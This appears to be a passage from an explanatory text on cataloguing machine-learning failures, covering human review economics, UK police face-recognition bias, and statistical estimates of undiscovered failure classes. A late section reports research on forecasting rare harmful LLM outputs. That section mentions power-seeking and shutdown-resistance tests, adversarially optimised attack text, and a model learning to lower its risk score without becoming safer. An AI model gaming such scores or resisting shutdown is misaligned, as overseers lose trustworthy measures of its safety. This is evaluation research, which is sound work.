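A warning takes the developer almost no effort, but it leaves users to deal with the failure themselves, and some can't. Accepting a failure is reasonable when the error does little harm and every remedy would be more trouble than the error itself, as when the camera counts some people twice in a weekly traffic report. The developer should write down who accepted the failure, why, and when they will look at it again, so that people can later tell it was accepted deliberately and not overlooked.

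### When human review is worth its cost

A simple calculation can show whether passing cases to people is worthwhile. Suppose a health insurer's app uses photographs of rashes to advise customers either to see a doctor or to wait. It makes 100,000 decisions a month, 15% of them on photographs taken at night. The app is wrong about 12% of the night photographs and 2% of the others. An error costs 50 on average, whether it leads to a needless appointment or a rash that gets worse. Nurses who review night photographs are wrong about 3% of them.

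| | Decisions | Errors | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, app alone | 85,000 | 1,700 (2%) | 85,000 |
| Night, app alone | 15,000 | 1,800 (12%) | 90,000 |
| Night, with review | 15,000 | 450 (3%) | 22,500 |

Reviewing every night photograph prevents 1,350 errors and saves 67,500 a month, before paying the nurses. Divided by 15,000 cases, that is 4.50 a case. The general formula for the most that a review is worth is

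(m − r) × c

where m is the model's error rate, r the reviewers' error rate and c the cost of an error. Here it gives (0.12 − 0.03) × 50 = 4.50. If the nurses cost 3 a case, the insurer gains 1.50 × 15,000 = 22,500 a month. By day, even a nurse who never made a mistake would be worth only 0.02 × 50 = 1 a case, so the insurer should not pay 3 to review those photographs.

Each number in the formula is uncertain. If the 12% came from a test on 400 night photographs, its confidence interval runs from 9.2% to 15.6%, and the value of a review could be anywhere from 3.10 to 6.30, so a nurse who costs 4 a case may or may not be worth it. The reviewers' error rate matters just as much, and the insurer has to measure it on reviewers doing the real job, when they are tired and can see the app's advice. If they are wrong 8% of the time, the value of a review falls to 2.

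The result also depends on whose losses the insurer counts. A customer whose infection gets worse suffers most of the harm. If the insurer counts only the 20 that an average error costs the company, a review appears to be worth 1.80, and the insurer would not provide a nurse.

### When one group bears the errors

The average error rate does not show who gets the wrong advice. Suppose a fifth of the night photographs come from customers with darker skin, and the app does far worse on these.

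| Night photographs | Number | Errors, app alone | Errors, with review | Most a review is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker skin | 3,000 | 1,200 (40%) | 270 (9%) | 15.50 |
| Lighter skin | 12,000 | 600 (5%) | 180 (1.5%) | 1.75 |
| All | 15,000 | 1,800 (12%) | 450 (3%) | 4.50 |

If nurses cost 5 a case, the insurer saves 7,500 a month by doing without review, but customers with darker skin get 930 more wrong answers a month than they would with nurses. Using the same cost of 50 for every wrong answer may also understate the harm to these customers. This would happen if their errors are mostly advice to wait, which leaves them sicker, while other customers' errors are mostly needless appointments, which waste an afternoon.

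The insurer could have a nurse review only the photographs of darker skin, where each review is worth three times what it costs. But that would mean sorting customers by skin tone, which may be unlawful and would make one group wait longer for an answer. Sorting by the brightness of the photograph is safer if dark photographs account for most of the errors.

A better method is to set a limit on error rates before calculating costs. The insurer might decide that no group's error rate may exceed 5%, then look for the cheapest way to achieve that. Review alone would not be enough, because it leaves an error rate of 9% for darker skin. Asking every customer with a dark photograph to take another in daylight might meet the limit and cost less than the nurses. The calculation in the first table could not have identified this solution because it compared only two options.

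### How well people catch a model's errors

The formula assumes that reviewers' judgement holds up when they work with a model. Experiments give reasons to doubt this.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on a system that screens passport applications for fraud. The software searched a large database and returned a list of similar faces, and the participants decided whether the applicant was among them. They made errors on more than half of the lists for adults. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students, so practice alone apparently does not help. Highly trained specialists were 20 percentage points more accurate. The task is hard because the software has already discarded everyone who looks clearly different. Face-matching software has improved a great deal since 2015,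 but better software also finds closer look-alikes.

Reviewers also tend to follow the model. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing a rating they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of these ratings wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the supposed AI was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Even the experts were much less accurate when the supposed AI was wrong, which is when review is supposed to help, though a wrong rating does not always mean a missed cancer.

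Rarity is a further problem because it makes people miss things they would otherwise see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects on a screen. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. A reviewer of gun alerts is closer to the second situation.

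Interface design can remove some of this overreliance. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people commit to an answer before seeing the model's, wait for the model's answer, or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing explanations did. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an operator who adopts one should expect complaints and perhaps workarounds.

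The evidence is more encouraging for specific warnings. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong told people how well a model did on particular kinds of input, as a failure catalogue does. The 225 participants judged hotel reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds with the model's help. The descriptions could improve their accuracy, partly because people overruled the model where it was weak and partly because they trusted it more where it was strong. Such warnings only help if users can recognise the kind of input described and do the task without the model. A birdwatcher can look again at a bird that the model often gets wrong, but someone who uses a translation app because they cannot read Khmer cannot use a warning about Khmer to correct the translation.

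### The Police National Database

British police and the Home Office have used most of these responses to address one known failure. Face searches of the Police National Database began in 2013, and the Home Office upgraded the software in 2021. Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office's own tests in 2022 found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. The Home Office therefore had evidence of the weakness before the National Physical Laboratory started its work.

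The laboratory tested the matching algorithm, made by the German company Cognitec, using a method and dataset similar to those in its 2023 study of NeoFace. In such a test, the researchers know whose photographs are in the database, so they can measure how often the software finds people who are in it and how often it returns somebody else when they search for people who are not.

The algorithm did very well on the first measure, but at a lower setting its false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects and 9.9% for Black women. Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance* describes the differences by ethnicity, sex and age as statistically significant.

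Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. A month later the council reversed the order because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 such searches to 3,500.

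The forces' complaint deserves serious attention, since security camera images are often poor and a strict threshold can reject the right person. But the number of possible matches is a bad measure of what they lost, because it includes wrong ones. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches, or 2%. If the same rate applied across Britain, 25,000 searches a month would produce about 500 positive matches. This is only a rough guide, because the Scottish figures come from one force and include searches of a separate database of child abuse images. The higher threshold might have kept nearly all of those 500 among its 3,500 possible matches, or it might have lost most of them. To choose between the thresholds, the council needed the number of confirmed identifications at each, but the documents that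 Wilding and Boffey quote give only the number of possible matches.

The Home Office defends the system by saying that people check every result. According to the government's *Summary*, a trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer then reviews the match, and both must look for other evidence before anyone acts on it. Police reissued their training and guidance to remind operators of these checks. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake.

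These checks surely prevent many errors, but they may do little to reduce the difference between groups. Suppose operators reject 90% of the wrong faces in every group. At the lower setting, 1,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database would return 99 wrong results, and operators would accept about ten of them. For white subjects, the figures would be 0.4 and 0.04. The rate for Black women would still be about 250 times as high. The reminder is also a weak warning, because knowing that the software often confuses Black women doesn't make an operator better at telling two of them apart.

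Several people who might have questioned the decision heard about the bias late or not at all. Home Office ministers learned of it in October 2024, according to a government statement on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, and the government published the results that December. The data-protection regulator, the ICO, had heard only the week before, about 14 months after the police chiefs. It called it "disappointing" and asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*.

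The government then asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to examine whether the bias had affected anyone. Its findings, published in November 2026, undermine the defence that people check every match. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-matching software, reports that in some cases officers "placed excessive reliance on potential matches without carrying out sufficient checks". Forces did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. The absence of reported wrongful arrests is therefore weak evidence that none took place. Forces also held custody photographs that they should have deleted, which exposes people who should not be in the database to false matches.

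The inspectors counted 291,341 searches of this kind in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. The rate under the higher threshold was 14%, and the difference suggests that forces had not gone back to that threshold, although the count may include searches of other databases.

The remaining response is to repair the system with a new algorithm from the French company Idemia. The Home Office chose it in an open competition, based partly on how the bidders' algorithms performed in its own tests, and the National Physical Laboratory then tested it too. In December 2025 the government expected to trial it in police work early in 2026. In November 2026 the Home Office announced in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces could start using it in 2027. By then, police chiefs had known of the bias for more than two years, and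 the old algorithm still had no replacement in general use.

The official description of the new algorithm has also become bolder. In 2025 it was that police "can" use the algorithm at settings with "no significant demographic variation", and by November 2026 it was that the algorithm is "without bias". The earlier claim is more careful because it covers only some settings and because a difference can be real without being statistically significant. The old algorithm also had a setting with much less bias, but police stopped using that setting within a month. Someone will have to choose a threshold for the new algorithm too, and forces may again ask for more leads.

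### The pause in Essex

Essex Police stopped using its live face-matching cameras after it identified possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) from the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator. The force stopped before the ICO arrived to audit it, and in March 2026 the ICO was still working with it on these risks.

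Essex police scanned 2.2 million faces and made 117 arrests in 2024 and 2025, according to Guardian figures in Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. That is about five arrests a month, or one for every 19,000 faces. A three-month pause in scanning probably lost the force fewer than 15 arrests, because officers would have caught some of those people in other ways.

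A pause was easier for Essex than it would have been for the national database. Live cameras were an addition to ordinary policing in one county, while every force in the country searches the database, sometimes to identify a murder suspect or a missing child. Short of a pause, police could have kept the higher threshold for routine cases until the replacement arrived and allowed the lower one for the gravest crimes, with a second specialist checking each result. This rule would have had its own problems, since a false match does more harm in a murder inquiry than in a shoplifting case. But it would have exposed fewer people to the bias while keeping the most important searches.

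### Who should decide

Engineers can measure how often a camera misses kneeling workers, but they have no special authority to decide what miss rate is acceptable. For most products, the person responsible should make and sign that decision after hearing from the people who would suffer from the errors. In a warehouse, that means the workers on foot as well as the drivers.

This arrangement is too weak when a system benefits some people and harms others who cannot opt out. The police forces knew better than anyone how useful the extra leads were, and they were right to report what they had lost. But the main harm of a wrong match fell on others, and the police in effect had the final say. Such a decision needs approval from someone who gains nothing from a lower threshold. In a company, that could be a safety officer who can stop a launch and whose pay doesn't depend on sales.

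The British government plans to give part of this role to a new watchdog. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. In extreme cases, the body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The government also wants independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. But it is not clear that the new body will decide which failures are tolerable. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, includes who will determine "the efficacy and acceptability" of each use of the technology among the open questions in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). Until that is settled, the choice of threshold could remain with whoever made it in 2024.

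### Fixing limits before the results are known

Whoever decides whether to deploy a model should set the limits before seeing any results. Once a team knows that its camera misses 12% of partly hidden people, a limit of 15% starts to look reasonable. If the police and the Home Office had agreed in advance on the highest false positive rate they would tolerate for any group, the argument in October 2024 would have been about whether to break their own rule. They could also have set a minimum number of confirmed identifications, which would have given the forces' complaint a fair test.

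The best objection to setting limits in advance is that people know too little at that stage to set them well. The developer of the forklift camera might demand a miss rate below 10% everywhere, then learn that most of the missed people are 30 metres away, which gives the driver plenty of time to stop. A good system can also fail a strict rule only because there is too little data, as the breast screening results for women from the poorest neighbourhoods showed.

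The limit should apply to the whole confidence interval, and the plan should name a response for each of three results. If the interval lies entirely within the limit, the launch can go ahead. If it lies entirely outside, the developer delays or restricts the product. If it straddles the limit, the developer collects more data and meanwhile allows only uses in which the existing precautions stay in place.

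People should also be able to change a limit that turns out to be foolish. If they do, they should publish the old and new limits together, give the reason for the change, and get approval from someone who doesn't benefit from the change. The developer should test the product against the new limit on fresh data, because the product will always pass on the old data if the limit was chosen to fit those results.

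## Estimating what the list leaves out

A company can set a limit only for a failure class that somebody has found. Kneeling workers are in the forklift camera's catalogue because they turned up among 200 misses, but a rarer problem might not have appeared there. The compiler cannot describe classes that nobody has found, but can estimate how often they will cause failures and, less reliably, how many there are.

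### Why the list is incomplete

Testers look for failures where they expect them. A team testing a speech recogniser will include strong accents and traffic noise, but may not think to include a parent whispering beside a sleeping baby.

Test data tends to omit the same cases as the training data, because teams often split one collection into two parts. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model trained on photographs in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. The model can separate the two by colour, so it calls a white dog a cat. If the test photographs come from the same collection, they contain no white dogs either, and the model gets a perfect score.

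The model would also label the white dog a cat with high confidence. To save effort, teams often have people check only low-confidence outputs, so nobody would check this one.

Finally, a released product receives far more inputs than its testers tried, including different kinds. A failure that occurs once in a million uses has a 99% chance of not appearing in 10,000 tests, but ten million uses will produce about ten such failures. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that failures nobody saw during development are therefore likely to become prominent after release. New customers, new slang and new work uniforms add failures that earlier testing could not have revealed.

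### Searching for confident errors

Finding confident errors through random checks takes a lot of work when the class of interest is rare. *Beat the Machine*, a 2011 workshop paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, considers a classifier that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and the classifier correctly labels 95% of the pages with hate speech and 95% of those without. Among 20,000 random pages, 20 contain hate speech and the classifier misses one. To find it, people would have to read thousands of harmless pages.

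The researchers instead paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to find pages that the classifier would get wrong. Workers earned one cent for every five pages they submitted, plus a bonus of up to 50 cents for each page the classifier misclassified. The bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. Trusted reviewers decided whether each page had been misclassified.

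The researchers needed several attempts to get the rules right. At first, workers waited up to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers began showing them the classifier's output immediately. Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Some cheated by submitting random pages and claiming that the classifier was wrong. The researchers therefore set a separate task for each kind of error, which let them quickly reject pages of the wrong kind.

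In the final version, 27% of the pages that workers submitted exposed an error in the hate-speech classifier. When reviewers checked pages drawn evenly across the classifier's range of confidence scores, only 9% did. For a classifier of adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier was 100% confident that the page was harmless.

A new model trained on some of these errors could recognise others, which suggests that they formed coherent classes rather than isolated oddities. It did poorly on the errors from the ordinary checks, so the two methods were finding different failures. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes a public contest on the same principle, in which people looked for unaltered photographs that humans interpret easily but models misclassify with high confidence.

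Lakkaraju and colleagues automated part of the search. Suppose a model classifies thousands of photographs as cats with high confidence, but a person can check only a fifth of them. The software first groups photographs that have similar features and similar confidence scores. It then selects a photograph from each group for the person to label, and returns more often to groups that have produced errors, while occasionally sampling the others. Unlike most slice discovery, this method doesn't need correct labels in advance.

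The researchers tested the method on film reviews, product reviews, other short texts and 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs. For the pictures, they trained the model only on black dogs and on cats of other colours. The method mostly checked groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and checked few white cats, which were included in the training data. It came closer to the best possible search than checking at random or starting with the model's least confident answers. It also did better than checking the photographs least like the training data, although that approach used information the method didn't have.

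The software works only if the errors cluster and the recorded features reveal the clusters. Otherwise, as Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge, it does no better than a blind search. The researchers also created the gaps in three of the four datasets by removing examples from the training data, and natural gaps may be less tidy. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines the two methods by deriving simple rules that approximate the model's confident predictions and giving them to workers as a challenge.

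### The share of failures from unlisted classes

These searches make the list longer but don't show how much is still missing. To estimate that, the team needs a random sample of failures from ordinary use. Suppose the helpline chatbot answers health questions, and reviewers check 3,300 randomly chosen answers from an English-language pilot. They find 200 wrong answers, or about 6%, and sort them into 35 classes.

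| Times seen | Classes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 18 | 18 |
| Twice | 6 | 12 |
| Three times or more | 11 | 170 |
| Total | 35 | 200 |

The classes seen only once show how much is missing. Take one of the 200 failures away at random and ask whether its class still appears among the other 199. It does unless the failure was one of the 18 that were alone in their class, so the chance that it would have been new is 18 in 200, or 9%. The next failure is in almost the same position, since it will join 200 others instead of 199. In general, the estimate of the missing mass, the probability that the next failure belongs to an unlisted class, is

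f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of classes seen once and n is the number of failures.

On average, f₁/n slightly overestimates the missing mass. If a class accounts for a share p of all failures, the probability of seeing it exactly once in n failures is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so on average it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to f₁/n. The probability of not seeing it at all is (1 − p)ⁿ, so on average it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the missing mass. The first quantity is larger, but only slightly when p is small.

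This is the Good–Turing estimate. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025), Alan Turing developed it while working to break the Enigma code in the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Turing had a simple demonstration of why it works, but Good later forgot the details.

Chang and colleagues also give an approximate 95% interval,

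f₁/n ± 1.96 √(f₁ + 2f₂) / n

where f₂ is the number of classes seen twice. Here it is 9% ± 5.4 points, or about 4% to 14%. If no class had appeared only once, the estimate would be zero, but that would not prove the list complete. Another of their intervals, meant for small counts, would still allow a missing mass of up to 1.8%.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose the same calculation for deciding whether to release software. The result, which they call a conservative upper bound, is conservative only on average. In their simulation of a program with 20 equally common bugs, the estimate was below the true value in 47% of samples of 25 reports and 43% of samples of 50. Someone deciding whether to launch the chatbot should therefore plan for the upper end of the interval, 14%.

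The 9% is a share of failures, not of answers. If the chatbot answers 20,000 questions a month and gets 6% wrong, it makes 1,200 errors, of which about 108 would belong to unlisted classes.

The figure also gives a wrong opening time the same weight as a wrong dose. Suppose 25 of the 200 errors could have seriously harmed someone, and seven of those were each the only error in their class. By the same argument, the chance that the next dangerous error belongs to an unlisted class is 7 in 25, or 28%. That estimate is very rough, but it suggests the list covers dangerous errors less well than errors in general.

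### When the estimate breaks down

The calculation assumes the failures are a random sample from ordinary use. If testers had searched for the failures instead, 9% would be the chance that the testers' next failure is new, and the chance for users could be very different. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make the same distinction between bugs people encounter and bugs an automated testing program finds.

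Lists of known bugs do not work either, because they usually record each bug once, however many people encountered it. Almost every class would then appear once, and the estimated missing mass would be close to 100%. A user who asks the same question ten times causes the opposite problem, because a class that only one person encountered looks common. Counting each class at most once per user reduces this problem.

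Reviewers also have to notice the failures. If they accept a fluent but wrong answer about an unusual drug, that class of failure will not appear in the table, even as a class seen once.

The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides the failures. If all 200 went into one class called "wrong answers", the estimated missing mass would be zero, and if each went into its own class, it would be 100%. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show this effect in *Blind-Spot Mass* with data from wearable motion sensors. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 groups. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of the movement gave 78. With each division, more of the data fell into groups with too few examples. The team should therefore set its rule for what makes a class before it starts counting, perhaps requiring that a single workaround cover every case in the class.

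The most serious problem is that future inputs may differ from the sample, and nothing in the sample would reveal the difference. If the helpline opens to Swahili speakers next month, the 9% figure will not apply to their questions. It also may no longer hold after the chatbot is updated.

Known failures can also hide others. If the chatbot misreads the name of a drug, nobody learns whether it would have got the dose right. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that such hidden failures can't affect more users than the failure that hides them. That limits the harm, but the team should still draw a new sample to look for them after fixing the drug-name errors.

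### How many classes are missing

The number of missing classes is harder to estimate than their share of failures. A lower bound that the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984 uses the classes seen once and twice:

35 + f₁² / 2f₂ = 35 + 18² / (2 × 6) = 62

so about 27 classes are missing.

The formula comes from assuming that each rare class turns up an average of λ times in a sample of this size. The probability of not seeing such a class is then e^(−λ), of seeing it once λe^(−λ), and of seeing it twice λ²e^(−λ)/2. If f₀ is the number of classes not seen, f₁/f₀ and 2f₂/f₁ should both be about λ. Setting them equal gives f₀ = f₁²/(2f₂). If some rare classes are rarer than others, more will be missing than this, so the result is a lower bound.

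If 27 missing classes account for 9% of failures, each causes on average about one failure in 300. But the estimated number of classes depends heavily on how many were seen exactly twice. If that number had been three instead of six, the estimated total, including classes already listed, would be 89. If it had been nine, the total would be 53. There may also be thousands of classes too rare to appear in a sample of 200.

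A team deciding whether to review more answers may care more about how many new classes it would find. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) describes the Good–Toulmin estimator, which forecasts that number from the same kind of table. The missing mass alone gives a rough ceiling. If the next failure has a 9% chance of belonging to a new class, another 100 failures should reveal at most about nine new classes.

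### Comparing two teams

A developer who has no random sample of failures can have two teams look for failure classes separately and compare their lists. Ecologists use this method, capture–recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked. Software engineers have used it with independent inspectors of the same program.

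Suppose team A finds 20 classes and team B finds 15, of which six are on both lists. Team B found six of team A's 20, or 30%. If it was equally good at finding all the other classes, its 15 are 30% of the total, so the total is

(20 × 15) / 6 = 50

The teams have found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 classes between them, which leaves an estimated 21 unfound. The estimate is rough because the overlap is so small. If the teams had shared four classes, the estimated total would be 75, and if they had shared eight, it would be about 38.

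The method assumes that the teams work independently and that no class is easier to find than another. Both assumptions usually fail, because people with similar training notice the same things. Suppose there are 100 classes, of which 30 are obvious. Team A finds 18 obvious classes and two others, while team B finds 13 obvious classes and two others. By chance alone, they would share about eight of the obvious classes and probably none of the rest. The formula would give a total of about 38 instead of 100. A large overlap may therefore mean that the list is nearly complete, or only that both teams tend to notice the same classes.

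If the teams instead divide the work, with one testing lighting and the other testing clothing, they will find few of the same classes and overestimate how many remain. It is better to have both teams test the whole product but choose people with different backgrounds, such as engineers for one and warehouse staff for the other. Somebody also has to decide whether "kneeling" on one list and "low posture" on the other are the same class. In the example, missing two such matches would raise the estimate from 50 to 75.

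The result is only a count. The 21 unfound classes might cause half of all failures or almost none.

### Unknown hazards on the road

Carmakers face the same problem with higher stakes. The International Organization for Standardization addresses it in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design or the sensors cannot cope with a situation. The standard applies to emergency braking as well as self-driving cars. It includes foreseeable misuse by drivers but excludes faulty parts and cyberattacks.

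The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are safe or hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The Accord's failure to brake at night for a dummy in a road worker's reflective outfit is now a known hazardous scenario, but it may have been unknown until somebody tested it. *What is SOTIF*, a guide from the engineering-software company Ansys, says the priority is to discover unknown hazardous scenarios.

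A failure catalogue covers the known hazardous scenarios, but the standard also requires the developer to evaluate the risk from unknown ones. According to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from the vehicle-testing standards organisation ASAM, the developer has to show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to encounter further unsafe ones. This is close to requiring a small missing mass, measured per mile driven instead of per failure.

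Test driving alone can hardly prove that self-driving cars are no deadlier than human drivers. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles this would take. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to travel about 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million = 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

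It takes even longer to show that the cars are safer than human drivers. If their true death rate were 20% lower, the same fleet would need to drive about 5 billion miles to prove the difference, which would take more than 200 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot demonstrate safety in terms of deaths by test driving alone.

Estimating the rate of more common events takes fewer miles of driving. In an email discussion of the paper, one engineer calculated that about a million miles would be enough to compare overall crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, replied that this holds only if the test cars drive in the same conditions as the human drivers, and in the same proportions. A million miles on sunny motorways would show little about how safely the cars drive in snow. Minor crashes are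 also a poor substitute for fatal ones if their causes differ.

Another objection is that developers already have evidence from simulations, track tests and design reviews before a car reaches the road. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, a researcher argues for calculating how much the miles driven add to that evidence. This is more realistic, but the researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on how confident people were at the start.

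### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Unseen failures are easier to estimate in language models, because a tester can measure how close a model came to failing. A model may refuse a dangerous request in 999 attempts and comply in the thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the probabilities of such failures to predict the worst failures in a much larger set of requests. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, whose models they tested.

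The method has four steps:

1. For each test request, estimate the probability p that the model produces the unwanted output.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher. The points often lie close to a straight line.
4. Extend the line to rarer requests and convert the scores back to probabilities.

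Suppose one request in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing the unwanted output, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. Raising the probability p from 0.1% to 1% reduces −log p by a third. If this trend continues, each further tenfold increase in the number of requests reduces −log p by a third of its current value. The worst of 10,000 requests would then have about a 4.6% chance, and the worst of 100,000 about a 13% chance.

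Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances, and on questions that test whether a model seeks power or resists shutdown. For the dangerous substances, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

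A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. The ten highest scores also vary from one sample to the next. The experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test, while a popular chatbot may receive billions of requests. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful text rather than of any harmful answer. The researchers also drew the test and deployment requests from the same source, so they did not test what happens when the kinds of requests change.

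The forecast can fail badly on real requests. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later tested it on messages to chatbots that were labeled toxic in a public dataset. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, in one example by a factor of about 60.

A likely reason is that a small sample often lacks a rare but risky kind of request. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of the requests used text that an algorithm had optimised to defeat the model. A test of 44 requests would usually contain none of these, while a deployment of 891 would usually contain at least one. The line then describes only the ordinary requests. The Good–Turing estimate has the same weakness, but the weakness does more damage here because the forecast is about the single worst case.

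To fix this, Schwarzer and Niekum retrain the model so that its riskiest scores do lie near the line. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60. A gentler version that barely changed the model improved forecasts on 33 of 40 new sets of real toxic messages. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. They also warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by giving the harmful answer later in its reply.

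If the developer knows what failure to look for, newer methods can estimate how often it occurs. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) started with models that developers had retrained to avoid an unsafe behaviour, such as writing code that leaks a password through its running time. They reversed the effect of the retraining until the failure became common, measured how often it occurred, and used that measurement to estimate the rate in the retrained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct testing. The method could estimate rates as low as about one in 100,000 with around 1,000 labelled outputs, while direct testing can take hundreds of thousands.

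Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their software pauses partway through the model's answers and gives more of the remaining attempts to the answers that seem to be heading towards the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score such methods that can penalise underestimates more heavily, which makes sense because an estimate that is too low may lead a company to release an unsafe model. These methods help estimate the error rate for a catalogue entry, but they can't reveal a failure class nobody has thought of.

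### Does a catalogue give false reassurance?

A long list may make a product look safer than it is. A buyer who reads 35 measured entries may assume that the developer has found everything important, and take less care with failures that aren't listed. An estimate of the missing mass could make this worse, since "9%" sounds precise even if the sample came from the wrong users. A seller can also lower the estimate by merging classes or sampling only easy questions.

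The reply is that a catalogue can state its own coverage, which an average accuracy figure cannot do. This reply is convincing for a customer whose use resembles the sample. It is weak for anyone else, and no formula can repair that. The statement should therefore describe the sample as prominently as the estimate, give the counts so that readers can check the arithmetic, and name the uses for which there is no estimate. For the health chatbot, it could read:

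We found these 35 failure classes by sorting 200 wrong answers from a random sample of 3,300 that version 2.3 gave to adults in English between March and May 2026. We put two errors in the same class if one workaround would prevent both. Eighteen classes appeared once and six twice. At least 27 classes are probably missing. In similar use, we expect about 9% of wrong answers (4% to 14%) to belong to classes not on this list. For errors that could seriously harm someone, the figure is about 28%, based on only 25 cases. We have no estimate for children, other languages, later versions, or people who try to mislead the chatbot.

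A clinic that treats adults in English could use these figures to decide how many answers its nurses should check. A children's hospital would learn from them that it needs to run its own pilot.

Many developers will have only the failures that testers and customers happened to report, not a random sample. They should not apply the formula to those reports. They could honestly write, "We found these classes through deliberate testing and customer complaints. We do not know what share of failures they cover."

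## Keeping the catalogue current and judging its quality

The health chatbot's developer measured the error rates for its 35 failure classes on version 2.3. Once version 2.4 replaces it, those rates describe a model that customers no longer use. The developer has to measure them again, and a buyer needs a way to tell whether it did.

### Turning entries into permanent tests

The simplest way to keep an entry current is to save the inputs behind it and run every new version of the model on them, which software engineers call a regression test. For the forklift camera's entry on crouching or kneeling workers, the test would consist of the 260 matching images, the threshold, the current miss rate of 20% and the highest miss rate the developer will accept. Once somebody has set up the test, a computer can repeat it in minutes.

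The team should compare versions image by image as well as in total, because an update that cuts the number of people missed in the 5,000 test images from 225 to 175 may still miss some people the earlier version detected.

| | New version finds | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version found | 4,715 | 60 | 4,775 |
| Old version missed | 110 | 115 | 225 |
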